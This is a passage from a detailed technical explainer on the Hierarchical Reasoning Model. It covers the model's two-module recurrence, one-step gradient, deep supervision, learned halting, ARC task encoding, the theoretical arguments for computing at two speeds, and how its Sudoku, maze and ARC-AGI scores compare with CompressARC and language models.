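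The paper also describes the low-level module as being "reset" after each cycle, but only the high-level context changes. The rules never clear z_L, so its last value in one cycle is its first value in the next.

### What makes one module "high-level"

According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, both modules are four-layer transformers with a width of 512 and eight attention heads (parallel mechanisms for passing information between cells). They differ only in their random starting parameters, so swapping those parameters before training would leave the model equally able to learn.

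The modules come to differ because of how HRM connects them. The low-level module updates more often and receives the puzzle directly. The high-level module updates once per cycle, and the output network produces the answer from its state, z_H, alone. By the end of every segment, z_H therefore has to contain a complete proposed solution, including every square of a maze. This is an odd requirement for a planner, since a person planning a route through a maze might first decide to head for the north-east corner and leave the individual squares for later.

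The names "high-level" and "low-level" describe only the model's architecture, because no training example contains a plan and the training loss depends only on the final symbols and the decision about when to stop.

The two modules also differ little in speed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments T is 2, so the slow module runs half as often as the fast one, although their description of the design suggests a long spell of detailed work under each plan.

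### One segment, step by step

A segment consists of N cycles, and N is also 2 in the experiments. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, lists the module calls this produces. Each segment has six, shown here with the numbers in brackets counting low-level updates:

| Call | Module | Calculation | Receives the error signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | z_L(1) = f_L( z_L(0) + z_H(0) + x ) | No |
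| 2 | Low | z_L(2) = f_L( z_L(1) + z_H(0) + x ) | No |
| 3 | High | z_H(2) = f_H( z_H(0) + z_L(2) ) | No |
| 4 | Low | z_L(3) = f_L( z_L(2) + z_H(2) + x ) | No |
| 5 | Low | z_L(4) = f_L( z_L(3) + z_H(2) + x ) | Yes |
| 6 | High | z_H(4) = f_H( z_H(2) + z_L(4) ) | Yes |

Calls 1 and 2 use the starting high-level state. Call 3 replaces that state with one that takes their result into account, and calls 4 and 5 use the new state. Call 6 produces the state that the output network uses to produce its answer.

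Each call passes through four layers, so a segment of six calls has an effective depth of 24 layers. HRM can run up to 16 segments on one puzzle, each continuing from the last, for a total effective depth that Jolicoeur-Martineau calculates as 384 layers. A full run contains 64 low-level calls and 32 high-level ones, all using the same eight stored layers.

### How the error signal travels

After a segment, the model's probabilities are compared with the correct solution to compute a loss. The loss is the average, over all cells, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right symbol. This logarithmic term is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The model is trained to reduce this loss.

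Training the model to reduce its loss requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the layers that produced the answer. Recurrent networks usually use backpropagation through time, which goes back through every repeated call. It has to store the intermediate results of all those calls, so memory use grows with the number of calls.

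HRM uses the one-step gradient instead. The gradient passes from the output network back through call 6 and then call 5 to the input network. Training treats the outputs of calls 1 to 4 as constants, so memory use does not grow with segment length. Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a theorem about networks whose states have settled, but Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM's states settle enough for the theorem to apply.

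Suppose call 2 wrongly rules out a 7 in some cell, and the later calls build on the mistake. Backpropagation through time could trace part of the error to call 2 and adjust the parameters to make that mistake less likely. The one-step gradient only adjusts how calls 5 and 6 respond to the flawed state they received. The early calls still improve with training because all the low-level calls share one set of parameters. A change calculated from call 5 also alters calls 1, 2 and 4 the next time the model runs, although the calculation does not measure whether the change helps them.

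### The outer refinement loop

HRM usually makes more than one attempt at a puzzle, one per segment. After each segment, the training loop computes the loss between HRM's answer and the correct solution, then updates the parameters before the next segment begins. The next segment receives the same puzzle, starts from the two states where the previous segment ended, and produces another complete answer. A puzzle that goes through all 16 segments therefore leads to 16 parameter updates. Researchers call this repeated scoring deep supervision.

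Between segments, the training program detaches the states. It keeps their values but discards the record of how the network computed them, so the error signal from segment 5 cannot reach segment 4. The full computation has an effective depth of 384 layers, but each error signal passes through at most the eight layers of the last two calls.

The model carries its two states from one segment to the next, but not its written-out answer. ARC Prize describes this loop less precisely, as feeding the model's output back into itself. The difference matters when the model is uncertain. If a cell has a probability of 0.55 for a 4 and 0.45 for a 7, the written answer contains only the 4, but the states can carry both possibilities into the next segment.

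Detaching also means that a segment gets no credit for making the next one's task easier, so training pushes it to reach the full solution immediately from whatever state it receives. If a segment filled in only ten certain cells and left the rest for later, as a person might, it would have a high loss on those cells, even if its partial solution made the puzzle easy for the next segment.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compare this procedure with how diffusion models learn to generate images. A diffusion model trains on images with added random noise and learns to recover the originals. One variety, the consistency model, learns to go from a noisy image to the clean one in a single step. HRM likewise learns to go from an unfinished state directly to the finished answer. The only substantive difference Ge and colleagues see is where the unfinished examples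 come from. The designers of a diffusion model add the noise themselves, while HRM's unfinished states come from its own earlier segments.

That difference may be important because a designer can make sure that a diffusion model trains on every level of noise, from slight to severe. HRM trains on whatever states it produces, and early in training these are poor. Ren and Liu argue that it therefore gets little controlled training on nearly finished puzzles, because its data contain very hard puzzles and complete solutions with nothing in between. They tried to fill this gap by adding easier copies of the training puzzles, with some blank cells filled in.

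### Learning when to stop

Running 16 segments on every training puzzle would be slow, and many of the segments would add little. HRM therefore learns when to stop, using a method Wang and colleagues call adaptive computational time. After each segment, a small extra output layer uses the high-level state to calculate two numbers between 0 and 1, which estimate the value of halting now and the value of continuing.

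The estimates come from Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that predicts how much reward will eventually follow from each available action. If HRM halts, the reward is 1 when the whole answer is correct and 0 when even one cell is wrong. Continuing earns nothing immediately but leads to another segment and another choice. These rewards give the two estimates after segment m the following targets:

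- For halting, the target is 1 if the answer after segment m is entirely correct, and 0 otherwise.
- For continuing, the target is the larger of the two estimates after segment m + 1. At the maximum number of segments it is just the next halting estimate, since the model can no longer choose to go on.

For example, suppose that after segment 3 a Sudoku still has two wrong cells, and the model estimates 0.6 for halting and 0.5 for continuing. The target for halting is 0 because the answer is wrong. If the estimates after segment 4 are 0.7 for halting and 0.4 for continuing, the target for continuing after segment 3 is 0.7. Training therefore lowers the segment 3 estimate for halting and raises the one for continuing, which makes the model more likely to continue from a similar state.

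The rewards include no penalty for computation, so a correct answer after ten segments receives the same reward as a correct answer after one. A small asymmetry in the targets favours stopping. Once the answer is correct, the target for halting is exactly 1, whereas the target for continuing is an estimate that always falls slightly short of 1.

In training, the model halts when its estimate for halting is higher than its estimate for continuing, provided it has run a minimum number of segments. The minimum is usually one, but with a small probability the program picks it at random between two and the maximum, so that training sometimes includes segments after the point where the model would have stopped. A training configuration for the HRM code posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, sets this probability to 0.1 and the maximum to 16.

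The full loss for a segment is the error in the answer plus the error in these two estimates. Reinforcement learning of this kind is often unstable, and researchers commonly stabilise it with a store of past experiences or a second, slowly changing copy of the network. HRM uses neither, and Wang and colleagues attribute its stability to the normalisation inside its layers and to AdamW, a widely used rule for updating parameters that keeps them from growing without limit. Elsewhere, however, they report training all the parameters with a related rule, Adam-atan2, so their explanation holds only if Adam-atan2 limits the parameters in the same way.

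When a puzzle halts, the program replaces it with a new one and resets the states to their starting values. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that HRM spent fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku-Extreme training example, or less than 48 layers of effective depth. Early halting saves less computation than this suggests, because the target for continuing depends on estimates from the next segment. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the released code runs an additional segment to get these estimates, so each parameter update needs two forward passes.

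In the released code, HRM's halting mechanism mostly determines how long to spend on training examples, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to spend less computation on easy puzzles and more on hard ones. Ge and colleagues found that evaluation doesn't use the learned rule and almost always runs the maximum number of segments, which keeps all the puzzles in a batch synchronized. They changed the code to follow the halting estimates and tried a range of stopping thresholds. This could save computation, since some difficult Sudokus were solved after only a few segments, but accuracy was highest when every puzzle ran to the maximum.

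After training, Wang and colleagues raised this maximum, for example from 8 segments to 16, and the longer runs improved HRM's performance on Sudoku. They had trained the model on about 3.8 million puzzles, so the result may not carry over fully to a model trained on 1,000.

### How an ARC-AGI puzzle enters the model

Sudokus and mazes follow the same rules every time, so HRM can learn those rules during training and needs only the grid at test time. Each ARC-AGI task has a different rule. HRM still doesn't receive the task's example pairs together with the new grid, although that would be the obvious approach.

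ARC Prize explains that HRM splits each task into separate pairs of input and output grids. The model receives a single input grid as a row of symbols, padded to a standard length of 900. The row is preceded by a learned list of numbers that identifies the task. The program finds this list in a large table, using a label that combines the task's code with a code for any rotation, flip or change of colours applied to the task.

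Suppose a task's rule is to mirror the grid from left to right. During training, the model receives one example's input grid at a time, together with the label's numbers, and has to produce the mirrored grid. A single input grid doesn't reveal the rule, so training has to adjust the label's numbers and the shared parameters until the network mirrors any grid that follows that label. At test time, the model receives the new grid with the same label. A copy of the task turned by 90 degrees has a different label because its rule is to mirror from top to bottom.

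The model therefore learns each task's rule during training, including the rules of the tasks it will later be tested on. Wang and colleagues trained it on 960 tasks: 400 from the ARC-AGI-1 training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. For the evaluation tasks, training used the example pairs but not the solutions to the test grids, so ARC Prize does not regard this as a leak. However, HRM can't attempt a task whose label was absent from training, so when ARC Prize verified the model on 100 hidden tasks, it had to run training and testing together, which took more than nine hours.

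The table of labels also makes the model's size harder to compare with that of other models. With 960 tasks and up to 1,000 altered copies of each, the table could have close to a million entries, each made up of many numbers. The usual count of 27 million parameters apparently excludes it.

HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had compared labels with the more obvious approach of showing the examples. That approach worked well on larger collections of similar tasks, but labels did much better with the small amount of data in ARC. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison.

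The program combines the answers to the 1,000 altered copies of a test grid by undoing the alteration in each answer, for example by rotating a grid back or restoring the original colours, and counting how often each resulting grid occurs. It submits the two most common grids as its two attempts. This vote happens outside the network and would work with any model that can solve the altered copies.

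On the other benchmarks, Sudoku and mazes, the model runs once per puzzle, without a vote. Wang and colleagues also did not train it on altered copies of the mazes.

### The reasons taken from the brain

Wang and colleagues introduce HRM with three principles from neuroscience. The first is hierarchical processing, in which higher brain areas combine information over longer periods and form more abstract representations, while lower areas handle immediate sensory and motor detail. This is their reason for having two modules. The second is temporal separation, in which the levels run at different speeds so that a slow one can steadily guide a fast one. This supports the update schedule, although they do not tie the modules to the theta and gamma rhythms they cite.

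Their third principle is recurrent connectivity. The brain has many feedback connections, and repeated passes through them can refine an early interpretation, though this takes longer. Wang and colleagues use this to justify running the same modules repeatedly.

"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" calls the one-step gradient more plausible than backpropagation through time because the brain is unlikely to replay a full record of its past activity in order to learn. For deep supervision, the paper cites evidence that rhythmic brain activity governs when learning takes place, from a paper on theta waves as a sign of active learning in infants. For adaptive halting, it cites the fast and slow systems of dual-process theory, along with findings that both kinds of thought share brain circuits. The brain might run these circuits for longer when a task is difficult or the reward is high. The paper also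 justifies keeping the reasoning in internal states by arguing that language is a tool for communication and not the medium of thought.

The brain's feedback connections resemble HRM's loop, in which each module's state affects the other. The link between theta waves and deep supervision is much looser, since HRM learns after every segment and has no rhythm that switches learning on and off. The one-step gradient avoids backpropagation through time, but Ge and colleagues observe that diffusion models do too, so this doesn't make HRM more biologically plausible than they are. The error signal must still travel backwards through the layers of each module, and it remains unclear whether the brain could do anything equivalent to backpropagation through a transformer's layers.

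Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the biological arguments make the design harder to understand. The original paper has no table showing what happens when each component is removed, so readers cannot tell which parts help or why the model has two states rather than one or three.

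## Theoretical arguments for computing at two speeds

Computing at two speeds might also have mathematical advantages that don't depend on any likeness to the brain. One argument, from research on automated planning, is that subgoals shorten a search. Wang and colleagues make three others, about what depth allows a network to compute, how a slow module keeps a fast one working, and why the one-step gradient is a reasonable way to train the two modules.

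### How subgoals shorten a search

Suppose a problem takes 12 steps and offers three choices at each step. A program that tries every path may have to check 3^12, or 531,441. Given the points that the solution reaches after four and eight steps, the program can instead solve three 4-step problems, which have 81 paths each, or 243 in total.

Bergmann and Wilke's *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language* gives the general formula for search time, taken from Korf (1987). With b choices per step, searching for a solution of n steps takes time proportional to b^n in the worst case. Dividing the solution into parts of n_1, n_2, …, n_k steps reduces this to b^n_1 + b^n_2 + … + b^n_k. The longest part dominates the sum, so equal parts save the most. With three choices per step, splitting a 12-step solution into parts of 10, 1 and 1 steps still leaves 59,055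 paths.

If every part stays four steps long, the work grows in proportion to the problem's length. A 24-step search then has 486 paths instead of 282 billion. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* identifies a set of assumptions sufficient for this change from exponential to linear growth.

One requirement is that the program can solve each part without disturbing the others, or it has to go back and redo earlier parts. Another is that the subgoals actually divide the problem. Planning programs often look for subgoals by solving a simplified problem that leaves out some details, but Bergmann and Wilke describe a small puzzle in which this fails. The puzzle can be put in terms of three switches. The first switch moves only when exactly one of the other two is on, the second only when the first and third match, and the third only when the first or second is on. Starting with all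 three off, it takes five moves to end with only the third one on. If the planner ignores the first switch, the other two seem to move freely, and its plan is a single move that turns on the third switch, which leaves the original problem undivided.

The calculation also assumes that finding the right subgoals takes no computation. Without guidance on where to put them, a program could choose any of up to 81 points four steps from the start, and then any of 81 points four steps further on. Checking all 6,561 pairs at 243 paths each takes about 1.6 million paths, three times as many as the search without subgoals. But the program checks no more paths than that search if it finds a workable pair within 2,187 attempts, so a planner can be wrong quite often and still save time.

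Experiments with planning programs show that subgoals can shorten the search for actions, but choosing them also takes computation. In a small grid from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020), a search guided by distance to the goal visited 28 squares without a subgoal and 13 with the best one. *Visual scoping operations for physical assembly* (2021) had programs reconstruct 16 target shapes. Planning a full series of subgoals reduced the number of states examined when choosing actions by roughly 19,000 to 27,000, depending on the search method, but choosing the subgoals took a lot of computation. Choosing one subgoal at a time kept much of the benefit with much less computation.

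There is probably no efficient way to find the best subgoals in every problem. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) studies options, which are sequences of actions that a planner can treat as one action, and proves that choosing the smallest set that makes planning fast enough is NP-hard. Bad choices can also make solutions much longer. According to *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, one automatic method sped up planning exponentially in some cases but produced exponentially longer solutions in others.

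A network could do the work of finding good subgoals during training and then reuse them on every new puzzle. This is the best case for applying the argument to HRM, but the puzzles don't suit it well. The parts of a Sudoku constrain one another, so a solver that fills in one box at a time will often have to change finished boxes later. A 30 by 30 maze has only 900 squares, and a search that keeps track of visited squares never needs to visit more than that, however many paths there are. HRM's training also doesn't particularly favor storing a subgoal in the high-level module, since the module's state has to contain the whole answer.

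### What fixed depth rules out

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers cannot carry out long algorithms because their fixed depth confines them to the complexity classes AC0 or TC0. These classes describe circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines both classes using circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose gates can each take any number of inputs. AC0 uses AND, OR and NOT gates, and TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

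TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting, so it is less limited than this may suggest. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that the case for going beyond TC0 depends on the widely believed conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 is a class whose circuits get deeper as the input grows.

If the conjecture holds, repeating layers can help a great deal. Suppose a network must decide whether a route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. It can first work out which junctions are two streets apart, then combine those results to cover routes of four streets, then eight, and so on. Ten repetitions cover routes of 1,024 streets. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve this problem if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length. Widening a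 fixed-depth transformer is a poor substitute, because its width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to solve problems outside TC0.

These gains come from a plain loop and don't require separate slow and fast states. *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can solve the same decision problems as threshold circuits whose depth matches its number of loops. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds a similar match for looped transformers that also receive blank symbols as extra working space, though the class of problems they can solve depends on their numerical precision.

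Adding a second level couldn't change the model's computational class. One HRM cycle consists of two low-level calls and one high-level call, which together form a 12-layer block that updates a pair of states. HRM repeats this block, so it is itself a single-level loop over a larger state. Wang and colleagues say that HRM could simulate any computer program given enough memory and time, but they say the same of the Universal Transformer, which has only one level.

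The argument also doesn't quite apply to HRM as people use it. With a limit of 16 segments, HRM has at most 384 layers of effective depth whatever the size of the puzzle, so formally its depth is fixed too. And a theorem about growing inputs can't show that an ordinary transformer is unable to solve a 9 by 9 Sudoku. Wang and colleagues' experiments with deeper transformers are better evidence for that.

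The theory also supports a more favorable view of chain of thought than that of Wang and colleagues, who call it a crutch. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) concludes that, under standard conjectures, chain of thought can solve more problems than looping and padding, although it is slower because it writes one symbol after another. Looping can do more when there are few steps. A chain of thought whose length grows only logarithmically stays within TC0, while the same number of loops solves the street problem.

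### Keeping the fast state moving

More loops are useful only if they keep changing the network's state. A recurrent network often approaches a fixed point, a state that another update would leave unchanged. Its updates shrink as it gets closer, so the later ones contribute very little. Wang and colleagues designed HRM's slow module to prevent this by giving the fast module a new fixed point to approach whenever it has nearly reached the old one. They call this process hierarchical convergence.

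For example, suppose the low-level state z_L is a single number that starts at 0 and follows the rule z_L ← 0.5 z_L + z_H. While z_H is 1, z_L approaches 2. After three updates, the high-level module changes z_H to 3, and z_L then approaches 6.

| Update | z_H | z_L before | z_L after | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
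| 4 | 3 | 1.75 | 3.875 | 2.125 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.875 | 4.9375 | 1.0625 |

Wang and colleagues plotted the size of the updates in trained networks and found the same pattern. In an ordinary recurrent network the updates quickly shrank towards zero. In HRM the low-level updates shrank within each cycle and jumped when the high-level state changed, while the high-level state settled more gradually.

A flat loop can also keep making sizeable updates if it settles slowly. In the example, the eleventh update is 0.1% of the size of the first. With a multiplier of 0.95 instead of 0.5, it is 60%. Wang and colleagues recognise this option but consider it hard to engineer, because a network that settles very slowly is close to one that never settles. In the one-number rule, any multiplier above 1 makes the state grow without limit. Their argument for two levels is therefore about ease of training, and a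 flat loop with better controls might work as well. Shakhvalieva and colleagues use such controls in a model with a single shared network. They shrink any update that is too large relative to the current state, then use a learned gate to set how much of each update to apply.

The size of the updates to z_L is also a poor measure of useful work, because adding random noise would keep them large without bringing z_L closer to an answer. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites looped language models whose states circle or drift instead of settling, and notes that this motion might be part of the computation or only a slow after-effect that delays its end.

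Settling early is fine if the network has found the right answer. *Solve the Loop* (2026) explicitly trains the loop to reach a fixed point, and the resulting models get there quickly. One with 27 million parameters, the same number as HRM, solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. Where the state settles matters more than how early it does. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) uses the broader idea of an attractor, a state or small group of states that the network tends to approach and remain near. Extra steps help if they bring the network to an attractor that gives the correct solution, but Ren and Liu found that HRM also has attractors that give wrong solutions.

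Finally, HRM's low-level module makes only two updates per cycle in the experiments. In the one-number example, z_L is still a quarter of its initial distance from its target after two updates, so the high-level module would interrupt its convergence rather than restart it afterward.

### Deriving the one-step gradient

The one-step gradient relies on the states having settled. Let s be the settled value of the high-level state, and let F stand for a complete cycle in which the low-level module runs until it settles and the high-level module then updates once. Because s has settled, another cycle leaves it unchanged:

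s = F(s, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters. Training requires ds/dθ, which measures how s would move if the parameters changed slightly. A change in θ affects s directly by altering F, and indirectly because F then receives a different s. Differentiating both sides gives the two effects:

ds/dθ = J · ds/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

J is the Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in F's output changes with each number in s. Moving both terms with ds/dθ to the left and solving gives

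ds/dθ = (I − J)^−1 · ∂F/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The implicit function theorem guarantees that this works if F is smooth and I − J has an inverse. The formula uses only the settled state, so there is no need to store the steps that led to it. But calculating the inverse is impractical, because HRM's state for one Sudoku has 41,472 numbers and J would have about 1.7 billion entries.

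The inverse can be expanded into a sum called the Neumann series, provided that the powers of J shrink towards zero:

(I − J)^−1 = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The first term covers the parameters' effect on the latest cycle, the second covers their effect through the cycle before that, and so on. Wang and colleagues keep only the first term, which leaves ds/dθ ≈ ∂F/∂θ. They apply the same approximation to the low-level module.

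A scalar example shows the size of the error. The rule z ← az + θ settles at θ/(1 − a), so the exact derivative with respect to θ is 1/(1 − a), while the shortcut always uses 1. The exact value is 2 when a = 0.5 and 10 when a = 0.9. In the second case, it would take 22 terms of the series to reach 90% of the exact value.

When the state is a single number, the shortcut's derivative has the right sign, and larger training steps could make up for its small size. A real state has many components that settle at different rates. If one has a = 0.5 and another has a = 0.9, the exact derivatives are 2 and 10, but the shortcut sets both to 1. It therefore changes the direction of the training step as well as its length.

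This is a problem for the hierarchical convergence argument. Slow settling keeps the network computing for longer, but it also makes J large, so the omitted terms matter more. The low-level module can settle quickly within each cycle, but that doesn't solve the problem, because J describes how the high-level state changes from one cycle to the next, and Wang and colleagues want that state to settle slowly.

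### The objection that HRM has not settled

Jolicoeur-Martineau raises a more basic objection, that HRM applies the shortcut before its states have settled. Deep equilibrium models, which use the same theorem, run a procedure designed to find the fixed point. HRM instead makes four module calls and then treats the next two as if they were at a fixed point.

Wang and colleagues' evidence of settling comes from an example with seven cycles of seven low-level updates, while their experiments use two cycles of two. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that even in the longer example, the high-level updates stay clearly above zero throughout, and the low-level ones become small only after many cycles. The low-level state is still far from settled after the first low-level update of a cycle, which is roughly where HRM applies the shortcut. Later measurements inside trained models also showed failures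 to settle.

The objection means that the theorem doesn't justify the shortcut, but the shortcut could still be useful. It is an extreme case of truncated backpropagation, a common method that sends the error signal back through only the most recent steps. If the rule with a = 0.9 runs twice from a fixed starting value, the exact derivative of the result is 1.9. The shortcut gives 1, which is closer than the theorem's value of 10 for a settled state.

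Jolicoeur-Martineau's solution was to send the error signal through every call in the last cycle, which needs no fixed point and greatly raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku. In the arithmetic experiment by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, however, results on unfamiliar puzzles were best when the signal went through only the last two of four cycles, so the most accurate gradient may not produce the network that generalises best.

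Wang and colleagues also argue that a brain could calculate a gradient at a fixed point using local learning rules, which change each connection according to nearby activity. This argument doesn't directly apply to HRM if its states haven't reached a fixed point.

### HRM as a dynamical system

Es'kin and Smorkalov study settling by treating HRM's states as if they moved continuously. They replace its updates with two differential equations, written here with T for the number of low-level updates in a cycle:

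dz_L/dt = f_L( z_L + z_H + x ) − z_L

dz_H/dt = (1/T) · [ f_H( z_H + z_L ) − z_H ]

Each state moves towards its module's output. The high-level state changes only once per cycle, but the second equation averages that jump into steady movement at 1/T of the low-level speed.

The network is at a resting point when each state equals its module's output. The factor 1/T does not change where this happens, because it multiplies a term that is zero there. Slowing the high-level module can therefore change the path the network takes, which resting point it reaches and whether it stays there, but it cannot create a new resting point with a better answer.

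Es'kin and Smorkalov want the correct answer to be a stable resting point. HRM may solve a puzzle after three segments and then run 13 more, and the extra segments must not move it away from the solution. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion is a classical test for whether a resting point is stable, but the full test takes too much computation for a state with hundreds of dimensions. They therefore use only its first condition, as a training penalty. In effect, this condition requires the diagonal entries of the Jacobian to average less than 1.

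A stable resting point must meet this condition, but an unstable one can too. Suppose a state has two independent components with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.1. Their average, 0.8, meets the condition, yet the first component moves away from the resting point. The continuous equations can also be stable when the actual updates are not. With a multiplier of −1.5, the state settles under the continuous equations, but each full-sized update multiplies its distance from the resting point by 1.5.

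The Contraction Mapping Model adds this penalty, or one that takes less compute and directly discourages the high-level state from moving at the end of a segment. The best version scored 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, but these penalties seem to account for little of this. In two comparisons, adding the second penalty for both the input and the high-level state raised accuracy from 80.3% to 80.5% and from 84.1% to 84.9%. In another comparison, a separate penalty that keeps the states for different puzzles from becoming too similar raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.1%. Because the model builds on TRM, which uses one network for both roles, its success isn't evidence for separate modules.

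The equations resemble standard models of neural circuits, in which activity moves towards a level set by its inputs and changes more slowly in some areas than in others. This makes HRM's two speeds a little easier to compare with the brain's timescales, but it doesn't make the way HRM learns any more biologically plausible.

### HRM as a diffusion model

Ge and colleagues treat HRM as a diffusion or consistency model. On this view, using the one-step gradient is ordinary training of a short network made up of the last two calls, so its justification doesn't depend on HRM settling to a fixed point. The comparison is incomplete because HRM's first four calls in each segment receive no error signal of their own, whereas a diffusion model's network is trained directly on each unfinished example.

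Ge and colleagues say that HRM corresponds precisely to a latent consistency model, one that works on internal states instead of images. Consistency models can produce good images in two to four steps, and a trained HRM can solve some Sudokus in the same number. But a network that quickly reaches a fixed point would also need few steps, so the similarity doesn't show which interpretation is right. Neither interpretation requires a slow module and a fast one. Ge and colleagues also ask whether HRM is truly recurrent or works more like a very deep network that runs once.

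They also suggest that a brain could learn long computations in a similar way, by improving each refinement step separately without replaying the whole sequence. HRM's version has two difficulties as an account of how a brain learns. It still sends errors back through the layers within a step, and it compares its answer with the complete solution after every segment, whereas someone learning to solve Sudokus rarely has the finished grid to check against every few moments.

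## Puzzle scores and what they measure

HRM drew attention in 2025 because Wang and colleagues reported that it solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, 5.0% of those in ARC-AGI-2, 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% of Maze-Hard. They compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, and with language models of the time. The table shows some of these results as Jolicoeur-Martineau later compiled them. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek's R1 are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer.

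| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Transformer of the same size | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract of the HRM paper describes nearly perfect performance on complex Sudokus and large mazes after training on 1,000 examples, but the model scored 55.0% on the Sudokus and 74.5% on the mazes. HRM came close to perfect on Sudoku only in a separate experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,831,994 puzzles. The ordinary transformer also improved with that much data, from zero to 16.9%.

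The Sudoku score is an average over about 423,000 test puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can hardly have affected it. The training run is a bigger source of uncertainty. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM tends to overfit quickly on small datasets such as Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, and that its training then becomes unstable. When a model overfits, it gets better at its training puzzles but worse at new ones. HRM's score can therefore depend a good deal on when training stops.

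### Results on hidden tasks

To check the ARC results, ARC Prize ran HRM on its semi-private tasks. The model solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks ($1.48 per task) and 2% of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks ($1.68 per task).

HRM scored 32% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, about nine points below its published score. ARC Prize expected some drop, because nobody has adjusted the public and semi-private sets to be equally hard, though it considered nine points the high end of normal. A model that had overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so chance alone could move a score of 32% by about nine points in either direction. HRM might therefore have done just as well on semi-private tasks as on public ones, or considerably worse.

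The two ARC-AGI-2 sets are matched for difficulty, so the scores of 5.0% and 2% should be closer. But the gap is only a few tasks, since 2% of 120 tasks is two or three. ARC Prize did not consider the result meaningful progress on the benchmark.

### Learning the tested tasks from their own examples

The ARC benchmark allows HRM to train on the example pairs of the tasks it is tested on, and a language model receives the same kind of examples in its prompt. But a language model can use them to answer a new task within minutes, whereas HRM needs a label for every task in advance and then hours of training. HRM's ARC score measures how well a network can learn the rules of a few hundred tasks known in advance from a handful of examples each, which is a different skill from inferring a new rule without further training.

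To test how much the other 560 training tasks contribute, ARC Prize removed them and trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%, about three-quarters of the original. ARC Prize concluded that HRM mostly performs test-time training, in which a network learns a task from that task's own examples shortly before answering. In effect, training stores a small program for each task in the network's parameters.

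The experiment doesn't fully separate the two kinds of learning. HRM still trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together, so what it learned from one could help with another. The ten-point loss is also a quarter of the original score, which is more than might be expected from ARC Prize's description of learning across tasks as having "limited benefits". A stricter test would train a fresh HRM on each task separately. ARC Prize did not have time to run this test, but guessed that the result would be close to the 21% it quotes for a method that already trains this way.

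### A method that trains on one puzzle at a time

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with a new, random network of only 76,000 parameters. The network has no training set and uses only the puzzle it is solving.

CompressARC searches for the shortest description of the puzzle. Its network turns a set of input numbers into a prediction for the colour of every square in every grid, including the missing answer. Training reduces the total amount of information in the input numbers and in the corrections needed for the network's mistakes on the known grids. Mistakes in the missing grid don't count towards this total, because the program isn't given the answer. If the network finds a compact description of the known grids, it has probably captured the rule, and the same rule will fill in the missing grid.

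In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on its direction from the centre: red for up, blue for down, green for right and yellow for left. After 50 training steps, CompressARC was copying the dividing lines from input to output. After 350 steps, it coloured the side boxes correctly. Liao and Gu examined the input numbers at the end of training and found that almost all the remaining information described the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions.

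With 2,000 steps per puzzle, or about 20 minutes, the method solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, one percentage point below the figure ARC Prize quotes. That is half of HRM's score, but the method's network has only about 1/350 as many parameters. An ordinary image network trained on the same single-puzzle data solved 0.75%, so training on the target puzzle isn't enough by itself. Liao and Gu designed their network specifically for ARC. For example, rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the network's calculations in the corresponding way, so it doesn't have to learn that the two versions are equivalent.

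Wang and colleagues point out that their ordinary transformer, which scored 21.0%, roughly matches this specialised network. They describe HRM's improvement over the transformer as more than twofold, although HRM's 40.3% is slightly less than twice 21.0%. The gain is real, but these scores don't show which part of HRM produced it. When ARC Prize trained a similar transformer with HRM's full procedure, it came within about five points of HRM.

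A program can score 40% on ARC-AGI-1 without learning. Liao and Gu's comparison includes one from 2024 that reached this score on a private set of tasks by searching through possible rules, with no neural network or training data.

### How many altered copies HRM needs

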